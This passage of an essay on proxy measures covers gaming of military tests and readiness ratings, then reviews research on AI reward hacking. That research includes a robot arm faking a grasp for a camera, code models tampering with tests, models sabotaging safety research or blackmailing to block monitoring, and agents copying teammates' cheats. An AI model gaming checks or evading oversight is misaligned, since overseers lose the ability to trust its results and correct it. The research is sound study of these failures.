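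In January 2014, James ordered the whole missile force to take another test. Of the 472 officers who took it, 95.6 percent passed. This supports the claim by Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, that none of the officers involved had needed the answers to pass. It does not show how many could have scored 100, or how well they would have done their jobs in a launch control center.

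The tests did not cover everything that mattered there. In 2013 a commander at Minot told crews to stop leaving blast doors open while they slept, an obvious security risk that veterans said was common, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps*. An officer with perfect scores could easily have had the same habit. Wilson thought fear of failure had also kept crew members from identifying and working on their weaknesses, which was presumably one purpose of the monthly tests.

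Visiting experts had missed the cheating. Welch also led the Defense Science Board task force, which visited Malmstrom in the second half of 2012, while officers there were sharing answers. PBS's *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (2014) pointed out that the task force's April 2013 report called the nuclear forces "thoroughly professional, disciplined". The task force had relied largely on visits and discussions, as Welch and Harvey's team did a year later. People may complain freely to visitors about inspections without mentioning anything that could end their careers.

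### The Navy's test at Charleston

At a Navy training site in Charleston, South Carolina, sailors cheated on an exam that was part of an advanced qualification for operating nuclear reactors. They needed the qualification to become chief petty officers, and many had asked to work at the site because they could earn it there. They moved their families, and some bought houses. They routinely worked 12-hour days training others and then studied for the exam.

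Welch and Harvey found the two cases very similar. In both, a test of whether people could do a task had turned into an event that could decide their careers. But the Navy's investigators examined only what the accused sailors did, not whether the Navy's own practices had contributed, so there is less evidence about the sailors' motives.

The rewards also differed. Malmstrom's officers could pass without help and wanted the last few points, while at Charleston the reward was the qualification itself. If the Navy had recorded only whether sailors passed, those who feared failing would have had as much reason to cheat as before.

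Many sailors elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear force thought their tests had little to do with the job. They had to memorize procedures that an operator should read from a checklist. They told the Department of Defense team that when too many people passed, examiners made the next test harder so that outsiders wouldn't say it lacked rigor. If the sailors were right, examiners were treating the failure rate as a measure of rigor and raising it with obscure questions. The sailors were describing other people's motives, but the team heard the same account often and found similar problems in the Air Force.

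### How much of this was gaming?

The officers who shared answers at Malmstrom were gaming the tests. They knew that a score from texted answers did not measure their knowledge, and they wanted the promotion that came with it. Some may have thought they were doing no harm, since they could have passed without cheating. Wilson said the few people at the center had believed they were helping others.

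Holmes's report suggests this attitude was partly a custom. According to the Observer-Reporter's *Air Force nuclear test cheating related to flawed leadership*, the report found that leaders demanded high scores while "tacitly condoning" ways of helping crew members who might fall short. Instructors at the training base in California had "conditioned" students to expect help with tests at their first posting. Three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, and a retired officer, Tony Carr, thought they had probably adopted the standards they found when they arrived. Many may therefore have internalized a duty to help their colleagues without coming to value the scores for their own sake.

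Wilson gave a narrower explanation. He said the cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at its center, and that the Air Force had found no cheating at the other two missile bases. But investigators at those bases had asked crew members what they knew and had not searched their phones. Since the Air Force had discovered the cheating at Malmstrom only through a drug case, its failure to find any elsewhere is weak evidence that there was none.

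The commanders' beliefs are harder to establish. In the investigators' survey, 60.2 percent of respondents agreed at least partly that their squadron leaders knew of improper behavior. One crew member called the leaders "just another generation of cheaters". These are subordinates' opinions, and the investigators concluded that no commander had known about the specific cheating at Malmstrom. A commander who knew that scores were false and still used them for promotions was gaming the system too, but one who didn't know may have believed that a perfect score meant a ready crew.

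Wilson said that leaders had forgotten that work in the field mattered more than work in the classroom. If he was right, this was attention substitution. But he was explaining a failure in his own command, and forgetting the goal is easier to excuse than tolerating fraud.

Internalization might explain why leaders demanded perfection. In January 2014 Hagel told people at a missile base that there was "no room for error, none", according to the Center for Public Integrity. An inspector who treats a half-inch error in a sticker as a major finding also resembles Merton's devoted official. But Welch and Harvey thought leaders demanded perfection mainly to protect themselves from outside criticism, and the mistakes of 2007 and 2008 had ended several careers. Without private papers or candid interviews, we can't tell how many of these leaders believed in perfection and how many feared another scandal.

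### Pass or fail

In March 2014, Wilson announced that missile officers would still need 90 percent to pass but that the Air Force would no longer record the score. He also planned to evaluate them much as the Air Force evaluated pilots. Over 17 months, each officer would take one test with reference books and one without, practice emergencies in a simulator, and do a real alert while an evaluator watched. Officers would have to memorize only the steps they might need in an emergency.

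These changes were part of a wider effort called the Force Improvement Program. Its team interviewed 835 airmen and surveyed another 1,800 at the three missile wings, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015). The team's work and Holmes's investigation together produced nearly 400 proposals.

A pass-fail test removes the reward for scoring above the passing mark. Officers who shared answers only to get perfect scores should then stop, and any who continued would probably do so out of custom or fear of failing. This prediction is hard to check, because reported cheating could also fall if officers learned to hide it better. Commanders still have to choose whom to promote, so officers may compete for good field evaluations instead. That would do less harm, because the evaluator watches them do the job.

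The Air Force also simplified the Personnel Reliability Program and, as Welch and Harvey had recommended, stopped using it for its nuclear security forces. According to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, these guards must now meet the Air Force's standards for anyone who carries a weapon on duty. The change removed the program's paperwork for a force that had 4,636 funded positions in 2021.

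GAO was less sure about the reforms as a whole, concluding that the Pentagon could not effectively tell whether they had solved the underlying problems. The Pentagon had divided the recommendations of its 2014 reviews into 247 actions and had closed 165 of them by May 2021. For many of the actions, it planned to judge success partly by surveys of morale and working conditions, but GAO found these surveys unreliable because of data entry errors, missing data and low response rates. Officials had updated the deadlines for unfinished actions but had not checked whether they were measuring the right things.

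A closed recommendation is itself only an indicator that someone has fixed a problem. In a separate 2015 review of the systems for commanding nuclear forces, the Pentagon made 13 recommendations. By 2021 it had closed eight, and officials told GAO they wanted to close four more because they had set up processes to keep working on the problems, though they had not solved all of them. The officials were open about this, so they were not gaming the count, but anyone who saw only the total would overestimate how many problems had been solved.

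## Readiness ratings in the wider armed forces, 2015 to 2026

The Malmstrom tests covered one job in one small force. Across the armed forces, the Pentagon relies on readiness ratings that commanders of tank battalions, fighter squadrons and warships report to their superiors. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Commanders Readiness Handbook* (2020), leaders use this information to plan for crises, decide which forces to send abroad, draw up budgets and report to Congress.

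### How a unit gets its rating

A unit's rating combines four measurements. The personnel level compares the number of people available, and their skills and ranks, with what the unit should have. The supply level shows how much of its authorized equipment the unit has on hand, and the condition level shows how much of that equipment works. The training level reflects how many of its essential wartime tasks the unit can perform to standard.

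Each measurement gets a level from 1 (best) to 4. These are the cut-offs the Army has long used for three of the measurements, without some refinements such as the lower condition cut-offs for aircraft.

| Level | People available | Equipment on hand | Ground equipment that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% or more | 90% or more | 90% or more |
| 2 | 80–89% | 80–89% | 70–89% |
| 3 | 70–79% | 65–79% | 60–69% |
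| 4 | Under 70% | Under 65% | Under 60% |

A unit's overall rating, which runs from C-1 to C-4, is the worst of its levels in the four areas. A battalion at level 1 for people, supply and training but level 3 for condition is therefore C-3. A C-1 unit has what it needs for its whole wartime mission, while a C-4 unit needs more people, equipment or training first. C-5 is for units that are reorganizing or changing their equipment.

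Rating a unit by the worst of its four areas avoids the problem that Ridgway saw in weighted scores, because extra people cannot make up for broken tanks. But a commander can then improve the other three areas without changing the rating, while a tiny improvement in the weakest area may raise it by a level.

A commander who thinks the overall rating is misleading may raise or lower it and explain why, but may not change the four measured levels. A battalion short of clerks might still fight well, for example, and one with excellent figures might have a new staff who have never worked together. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Readiness Reporting* (2020) requires commanders to report personally, with a written assessment and remarks every time. Commanders can use this discretion to correct for a bad measure, but an ambitious officer can also use it to inflate a poor rating. Superiors can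 at least compare the commander's rating with the measured levels.

### One night sight

*Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2022) contains the U.S. Army's current rules. A hypothetical battalion shows how moving parts between vehicles can change a rating under the cut-offs above.

Of the battalion's 40 tanks, 27 are fully working, which is 67.5 percent, or level 3. Among the other 13, tank A has a broken machine gun and a working night sight, and tank B has the reverse. Both can drive and fire their main guns, but suppose either fault keeps a tank from counting as fully working. Mechanics move the sight from tank A to tank B. Now 28 tanks are fully working, which is exactly 70 percent, or level 2. If the battalion's other three levels are 2 or better, its overall rating rises from C-3 to C-2.

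The battalion has the same number of working guns, machine guns and night sights as before. Both tanks can still fight by day, but only one can fight well at night. The mechanics have spent an afternoon on the swap, and tank A now needs two parts instead of one.

If a unit could fix a broken item with a part from another item, an older Army rule let it count the broken item as working only after it had moved the part. The rule prevented a false report, but it gave a commander who wanted the higher rating a reason to order the swap.

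Sometimes a swap does help. If tank A had a ruined engine, its night sight would be useless there, and moving it could give the battalion another tank that could fight. The rating would rise by the same amount whether or not the swap helped, so headquarters could not tell the difference. Crews also swap parts for reasons unrelated to ratings. Task & Purpose reported in October 2025 that Navy crews were taking parts from other jets and submarines because new parts were slow to arrive. GAO found that the practice adds to costs and workload and, when overused, reduces the number of aircraft available in the long run.

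### Ready for what?

In *Military Readiness* (1995), Richard Betts argued that nobody can say whether a military is ready without saying what it should be ready for, how soon, and with which forces. He separated operational readiness, or how quickly existing units could fight well, from structural readiness, or how quickly the country could field a force large enough for the war in question.

Operational readiness and the size of the force compete for money. A government can spend a billion dollars on fuel and spare parts, which will improve its squadrons this year, or on new aircraft, which will give it more squadrons in several years. Unit ratings measure only operational readiness, so an air force could have every squadron rated C-1 and still be too small to win.

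A readiness rating depends on the mission as much as on the timing. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a tank battalion might spend a year preparing to patrol towns on foot, which left it ready for its next job but not for the tank battles it existed to fight. The Army therefore rated units separately for the mission they were designed for and the one they had been given. A low rating for tank warfare in those years did not indicate goal displacement, because the Army had knowingly given such battalions different work.

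More recently, American units in Germany trained Ukrainian soldiers. In *Military Readiness*, GAO testimony to the Senate, Maurer (2026) reports that units which often served as trainers gained in morale, practice and knowledge, and that their readiness reports may not capture these gains. Other units had to cancel or move training because the ranges were full.

### Certifying training that never happened

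A training level depends on honest records of what soldiers have done. In *Lying to Ourselves*, an Army War College monograph, Wong and Gerras (2015) argued that Army officers routinely signed false records. Their evidence came from discussion groups with officers across the Army, according to *Army's paradox*, an article by Allen, a colleague of theirs at the college.

The best figure in the argument came from Leonard Wong, who in 2002 added up all the training that higher headquarters required of a company, a unit of perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers. The total was 297 days a year, but the company had only 256 days available. A commander who spent every available day on required training could have completed only 86 percent of it, with no time left for any training the commander thought the company needed.

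Superiors still asked for confirmation that everyone had finished everything. In one case, a squad picked its brightest member to take an online course nine times so that each soldier would have a certificate. Officers seldom called this lying. They talked about checking the box or giving headquarters what it wanted, which helped them avoid seeing it as a question of honesty. Wong and Gerras concluded that officers who repeatedly had to vouch for things they had not done became ethically numb.

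Officers also made false reports outside training, such as misstating a trusted sergeant's weight on an evaluation or writing off a shipping container of surplus sunglasses. Wong and Gerras acknowledged that they might only have identified something that had always existed in the Army and in most large bureaucracies.

People are reluctant to tell such stories about themselves, so the stories are fairly good evidence that the practice existed. They are much weaker evidence of how common it was, because the study did not survey a representative sample, and officers who had never signed a false report may have had little to say in the discussion.

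These officers may not have lost sight of the goal. The one who skipped a mandatory class, certified it anyway and took the company to the rifle range may have lied about an indicator to make time for work that served the goal. This fits the definition of gaming, but the work itself has not been displaced. The harm comes later, when someone far away believes the certificate. Allen writes that falsification had become so common that senior leaders did not trust the Army's own assessments.

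The numbness is more worrying than the individual lies. An officer who starts by falsifying a pointless report has to decide which reports are pointless. After ten years, the officer may stop making that decision and sign a false report about ammunition or brakes in the same way. Gaming would then have become something closer to attention substitution.

### The Fitzgerald and the John S. McCain

On June 17, 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. On August 21, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Both destroyers were based in Japan.

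Navy crews must earn certificates in skills such as seamanship and air defense and renew them before they expire. In September 2017, GAO told Congress that 37 percent of the warfare certificates held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June, up from about 7 percent in early 2015. More than two-thirds of the expired certificates had been out of date for at least five months.

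GAO had warned in May 2015 that the ships in Japan were too busy for dedicated training periods. Crews in the United States had such periods, but the Navy expected crews in Japan to train between missions, and the number of missions grew. The crews were also tired. A 2014 Navy study had found that sailors were on duty 108 hours a week, compared with a standard of about 80.

When a certificate expired, the ship's superiors could still let it sail if they approved a written plan to manage the risk. These waivers were meant to be exceptions but became a routine way to keep ships available, because everyone saw a missed mission immediately, while a crew's poor seamanship might go unnoticed for years. After the collisions, the Navy canceled the existing waivers for ships in Japan.

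The case differs from the Army's because the certificates were accurate, and anyone could see that they had expired. A waiver then allowed the ship to sail anyway, with a plan on file substituting for a trained crew.

The expired certificates do not prove that missing training caused the deaths. Some covered skills unrelated to avoiding a merchant ship, such as air defense. On the McCain, sailors moved control of the steering from one console to another and wrongly believed they had lost it, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. The sailors did not understand the ship's equipment. More training would probably have helped to prevent this, although the design of the controls also confused them.

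In its Comprehensive Review of 2017, the Navy said that the risks had built up slowly. People in the western Pacific had grown so used to them that they no longer recognized that their system for assessing readiness had stopped working. This describes attention substitution, and it is plausible because each waiver covered one ship for a limited time and nobody approving it had to consider all the others. But somebody signed each waiver, and the Navy had a reason to prefer an account in which risk accumulated to one in which particular admirals accepted it. North Korea was testing missiles that year, and the admirals may have thought that an overworked destroyer was better than none.

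In 2025 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship. Nobody was hurt, but the carrier was badly damaged and the Navy removed its commanding officer. According to Maurer, investigators named fatigue as a key factor, and crew members described a "just get it done" atmosphere. In 2024 GAO had found that the Navy's data on its crews were unreliable, so the Navy did not know how large its gaps in skill and experience were. The Navy partly agreed with GAO's 11 recommendations on this but still had to act on them as of February 2026.

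### What auditors found in 2025 and 2026

Most recent audits examine whether equipment works, which is easier to check than whether a crew is well trained. None of the Army ground vehicles in a September 2025 GAO report met the Army's goal in fiscal year 2024 (Minadeo and Wilson, 2025, *No Army ground vehicles met service's readiness standard in FY-24, GAO finds*). Of 27 Army and Air Force aircraft types that Maurer discusses, 25 missed their goals that year, 19 of them by more than ten percentage points.

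These figures are some evidence against widespread gaming. If commanders could easily make an aircraft count as working, far more of them would have met the goals. Commanders may still have inflated the figures somewhat, and it is harder to hide a broken engine than to hide that a class never took place.

The number of aircraft that count as working depends on the definition. An F-35 fighter is "mission capable" if it is safe to fly and can perform at least one of its missions, and "fully mission capable" if it can perform all of them. In fiscal year 2025, every version of the F-35 fell at least ten percentage points short of its minimum target on the first measure and more than 35 points short on the second. The Navy's minimum target for full capability was 58 percent, so fewer than 23 percent of its F-35s were fully mission capable. Across all versions, the share was about a quarter, according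 to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

Both measures also leave out aircraft that are not in a unit's possession, such as those at a repair depot. Suppose a service has 100 fighters, 20 of them at the depot, and 48 of the other 80 can fly a mission. The mission capable rate is 60 percent, although only 48 percent of all the fighters can fly a mission. If the depot falls behind and keeps aircraft longer, the rate may not fall.

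The Air Force's depots have fallen behind schedule, but how far depends on which deadline is used. The Air Force sets a target date before an aircraft arrives and revises it when mechanics find unexpected problems. In fiscal year 2024, 73 percent of aircraft were late by the original date and 34 percent by the revised one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unplanned Depot Repairs on the Rise, but USAF Metric Undercounts Delays*. If the revised dates were all later than the original ones, more than half of the late aircraft were no longer counted as late. Air Force Times' *Air Force underestimating aircraft maintenance delays, GAO finds* (2026) quotes the GAO report as finding that timeliness was getting worse by the original target but had improved since 2023 by the revised one.

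Revised dates have a legitimate use, since a depot manager who finds a cracked wing needs a new schedule and the mechanics aren't to blame for the crack. But the rules also let officials revise the date after the work is finished, when it can no longer help anyone plan. The Air Force tracks both dates but, as GAO notes, mainly reports its performance against the revised one. This looks like gaming, although managers may simply have thought that a depot should be held responsible only for delays it could control, and in either case the squadron is without its aircraft while it waits.

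### Changes in what is counted and published

In fiscal year 2022, the Navy began to put less emphasis on the percentage of aircraft that worked and more on the number, and the Marine Corps did the same a year later. The number can rise while the percentage falls. For example, if a fleet grows from 500 aircraft to 600 and the number that work rises from 350 to 372, the percentage that work drops from 70 to 62.

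A commander fighting a war needs a certain number of aircraft, so the count is arguably closer to the goal. The rate is a better test of how well a service maintains the aircraft it has. Maurer reports that GAO could no longer compare these fleets with annual rate goals after the change. Before the change, only one of the Navy and Marine Corps aircraft types that GAO reviewed had met its goal even once since 2015. Officials may have switched to escape a measure that made them look bad, or because years of failure had convinced them that it was the wrong measure. Publishing both figures would remove most of the suspicion that they were hiding poor results.

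The public can also see less of the record. GAO's June 2026 report on the Air Force's refueling tankers left out information that the Pentagon considered too sensitive, including, according to Legis1, the yearly availability and mission capable rates. Legis1 also reports that GAO asked the Air Force to start measuring the fleet's ability to refuel other aircraft, which is its purpose, and that the Air Force agreed.

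GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Costly Attack Submarine Maintenance Challenges* (August 2026) is likewise the public version of a classified report. It still says that the Navy lost more than 15,000 operational days in ten years to late maintenance and idle time. That equals about four submarines out of action at all times, in a fleet of 44 in 2025.

Some of this secrecy is justified, since an enemy would like to know how many tankers can fly. Congress can still read the fuller versions, but outside researchers and reporters lose a way to check the Pentagon's claims. Campbell thought such outside checks were one of the better protections against a corrupted measure.

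### Could the armed forces do without ratings?

An official in Washington choosing between two battalions for a war next month cannot visit both. Without ratings, the choice would depend on reputation or on which general argued better. Ratings also revealed real problems. In 2017 the Navy's certificates correctly indicated a problem, and its leaders would have done better to act on it than to abolish the certificates.

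J. A. Stockfisch, an analyst at RAND, saw the need for information but thought central control distorted it. In *Incentives and Information Quality in Defense Management* (1976), he argued that when high officials use the budget to manage the armed forces in detail, each part of the organization presents information in whatever way favors its own funding. A staff that gets its figures wrong finds out fairly quickly in wartime but may never find out in peacetime. Stockfisch thought better data would not help unless people had a reason to want the truth. He proposed giving each service a large fixed budget and more freedom to divide it.

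His argument was mostly about studies of weapons and combat, but it raises a difficulty for readiness ratings too. A battalion commander who hopes for promotion wants a high rating, while a service asking Congress for money may want a low one. The F-35 program office, for instance, estimates that the services will need $13.7 billion more than previously planned through fiscal 2031, Military Times reports. About $2.2 billion is for a new plan to improve readiness, and the rest covers the gap between what the services had budgeted and what the aircraft's upkeep requires. Poor readiness figures help make the case for both. Ratings can therefore be too low as well as too high. Stockfisch's remedy would reduce the services' incentive to report low ratings but would not change the commander's incentive to report high ones. It would also leave each service freer to follow its parochial interests.

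The other reply is that much of the falsification comes from overload, and the Army evidence supports it. No company commander could fit 297 days of requirements into 256 available days, so even an honest one would have had to report failure every year. Ambition explains why commanders were unwilling to do that, but if the requirements had been possible to meet, many of them would presumably have had nothing to hide. Wong and Gerras therefore advised the Army to limit its demands, admit the problem and report truthfully.

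Overload explains less about the Navy in 2017, because the Navy was short of ships and sailors. Fewer forms would have given crews a little more sleep, but someone would still have had to refuse some of the fleet commanders' requests for ships. Overload explains hardly anything about the depots, where managers moved deadlines after the work was finished.

Researchers could test these explanations. If overload causes false reports, cutting requirements should reduce them even when commanders' careers still depend on the results. If ambition causes them, commanders should keep falsifying whatever counts most toward promotion. The Army dropped some of its mandatory training in 2018, so researchers could start by repeating Wong's count and the discussion groups.

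## Proxy pursuit in trained AI systems, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races but scored it by the game's points, which a player also earns by hitting targets along the course. The program found a spot where it could hit the same three targets again and again. It crashed into other boats, set its own boat on fire and never finished the race, but collected more points than it could have by following the course. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) uses the case to show how a system can do well by an indicator and fail completely at the goal.

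A battalion commander who orders a pointless swap of parts may want a better rating to help his career. The boat program's behavior, by contrast, came from reinforcement learning, a training procedure in which a program tries moves, at first more or less at random, and the moves in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Nothing in the procedure refers to winning, so if circling three targets scores well, the procedure strengthens circling just as it would have strengthened good racing.

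AI researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system earns a high training or test score in a way its designers did not intend. Some cases look like deceit. Researchers once trained a robot arm to grasp a ball and judged it through a single camera. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Training could have produced this behavior in a machine with no idea that anybody was watching, because attempts that looked like grasps got good scores.

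### When a higher score means a worse answer

Nobody can write a simple rule that scores how helpful a chatbot's answer is. Developers therefore ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second program, called the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the score. The score is an indicator of what people like, and developers need to know how far they can train a chatbot to raise it before higher scores no longer mean more helpful answers.

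Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then raise the score a small model gave and see how the large model's score changed.

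One way to push is best-of-*n* sampling. A language model writes *n* answers to the same question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score from the reward model. The larger *n* is, the more the chosen answers differ from what the language model would ordinarily write. Gao and colleagues measured this difference by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-*n* it is

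KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

with natural logarithms. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score *R* closely followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where the starting model has a score of zero. The number α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how strongly further pushing works against the improvement.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.1. Then *R* = *d* − 0.1*d*². The slope is 1 − 0.2*d*, so the true score rises until *d* = 5, where it reaches 2.5, and then falls. At *d* = 10 the answers are no better than the starting model's.

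| Answers per question (*n*) | *d* | True score (*R*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

With these figures, no developer could reach the peak by best-of-*n*. But β is larger for a poorer reward model. If β were 0.25, the true score would peak at 1.0 with about 150 answers per question, and choosing from 60,000 would lower it to 0.66. The reward model's own score would keep rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

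Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as the reward models got larger. For reinforcement learning, the best formula was *d*(α − β log *d*). Its curve bends more slowly, but reinforcement learning also moves a model much further from its starting point.

They attributed the decline mostly to what Manheim and Garrabrant called the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the examples that people have compared, so the reward model scores longer answers higher, even when they are so long that nobody would want to read them.

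The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because its "truth" was another reward model, and Gao and colleagues point out that people's recorded choices can also differ from what they really want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that a better indicator requires far more data, because performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the best performance means raising that number to the fourth power, so a developer with 10,000 comparisons would need 10¹⁶.

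### The right reward and the wrong goal

An AI system can also end up pursuing a proxy when the score is exactly right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else scored. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right end.

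The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, where an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something that matched the intended goal only in training. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same points on every training level, so the score did not distinguish between them, and running right was apparently easier to learn.

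The usual measure of success could easily have hidden the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a program trained in the same way got the coin on 59.13 percent of the altered levels. A baseline program got it on 55.50 percent, since a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. Without that comparison, the first figure could be mistaken for evidence that the program had half learned the goal.

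Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels made the program much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original experiment and found that spreading the coin over only the last fifth of each training level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. In both cases, training included levels where running to the right was not the same as getting the coin.

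Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization affect a system's score differently. The boat program, which hacked its reward, scored very well under a flawed rule. The CoinRun program, whose goal misgeneralized, scored badly once the coin moved, although its rule was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system with a misgeneralized goal can behave as intended throughout training and safety testing and go wrong only when people start to use it.

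Another of Langosco and colleagues' games comes closer to goal displacement as Merton described it. The program moved through a maze with keys and locked chests. Each chest used up one key, and only opening chests earned points. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key helped the program score. The researchers then put twice as many keys as chests in the maze. The program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which was displayed in a corner of the screen.

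Here a means replaced an end in the program's behavior. But an official who clings to a rule once learned what the rule was for, whereas the experiment gives no evidence that the program first pursued chests and later switched to keys. It may have only ever pursued a mixture of goals that happened to lead it to open chests.

### Language models that cheat on tests

Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach language models to write code, with automatic tests as the score. A model can pass such a test without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the test runs or by listing the expected answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, reports results from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools. In one set of tasks, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited such weaknesses 0.6 percent of the time,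 while R1-Zero, a version of it with extra reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 percent of the time. The comparison suggests that this kind of training encourages cheating, but it covers a single family of models, and the survey warns against combining such rates across different tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect more intelligent systems to be better at gaming proxies. This is plausible where gaming a proxy takes skill, such as finding a flaw in a grading program, but it may not hold everywhere. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the true score peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial model for both.

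A model that learns to cheat may also develop more worrying behavior. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its training. Then they trained it on coding tasks from the company's production work in which the cheats succeeded. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded it for these other behaviors. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broader bad behavior emergent misalignment.

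Most surprisingly, when a small change to the instructions presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehavior did not follow. Both versions earned their reward by cheating, but what they learned from it seems to have depended on whether the cheating broke a rule. There may be a loose parallel with the American officers who signed one false report after another and, in Wong and Gerras's view, became ethically numb. An officer whose superior had openly called the reports a formality might have stayed more careful about other matters.

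Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, on 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so a model could pass only by cheating. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then tested for misaligned behavior, such as blackmailing someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system or framing a colleague for a legal violation. Misalignment rose as cheating became more frequent, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat or where the instructions had approved of cheating.

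They also tried to give the model a favorable view of cheating beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults in tests. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favorably and maintained that position in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on such documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

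The model's stated opinion changed, but that opinion did not determine what it learned next, so asking a model about its motives may not reveal them. Jose and Stastny think it is easier to give a model a new association than to override an old one, such as a link between cheating and bad character. Their evidence is that documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views did produce cheating models with those views.

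Other attempts have been less successful. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier outside replication found no measurable benefit from instructions that approve of cheating. When researchers trained two other open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of coding tasks without first describing the cheats to them, both learned to cheat often, but neither became more misaligned on Anthropic's tests. This may be because the models differ, or because the earlier descriptions taught Anthropic's model to see cheating as a single kind of bad behavior. So it is well established that models learn to cheat on faulty tests, but not that cheating usually makes them worse in other ways.

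### Cheating that spreads among agents

Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied language models working in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single session of a model that can read files, run tests and submit work. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout.

Each agent got a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so a correct solution would fail. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' submissions.

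These are results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI agent, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

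Vaid considers two explanations, that the label may work as permission or that the record may show agents a method that passes. The evidence supports both. When agents also read in the record that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent, although the method was still there to copy. In another experiment, the note about acceptance raised cheating among lone agents to 30 of 68 without showing them a method. But permission does not easily explain why a third of the agents cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had almost always rejected.

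Some agents may also have misunderstood what the user wanted. An agent that treats the test as the best statement of the task has a reason to satisfy it, though not to break an explicit rule to do so. When the record included an admission that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86 to 44 percent for gpt-4.1, an older model, but only from 95 to 81 percent for gpt-5.6-luna.

Cheating carried over to new problems, but only in some conditions. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat. The figure was 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater and no labels, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On the next problem, none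 of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But this may not hold for other Claude models or tasks. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a result Vaid acknowledges.

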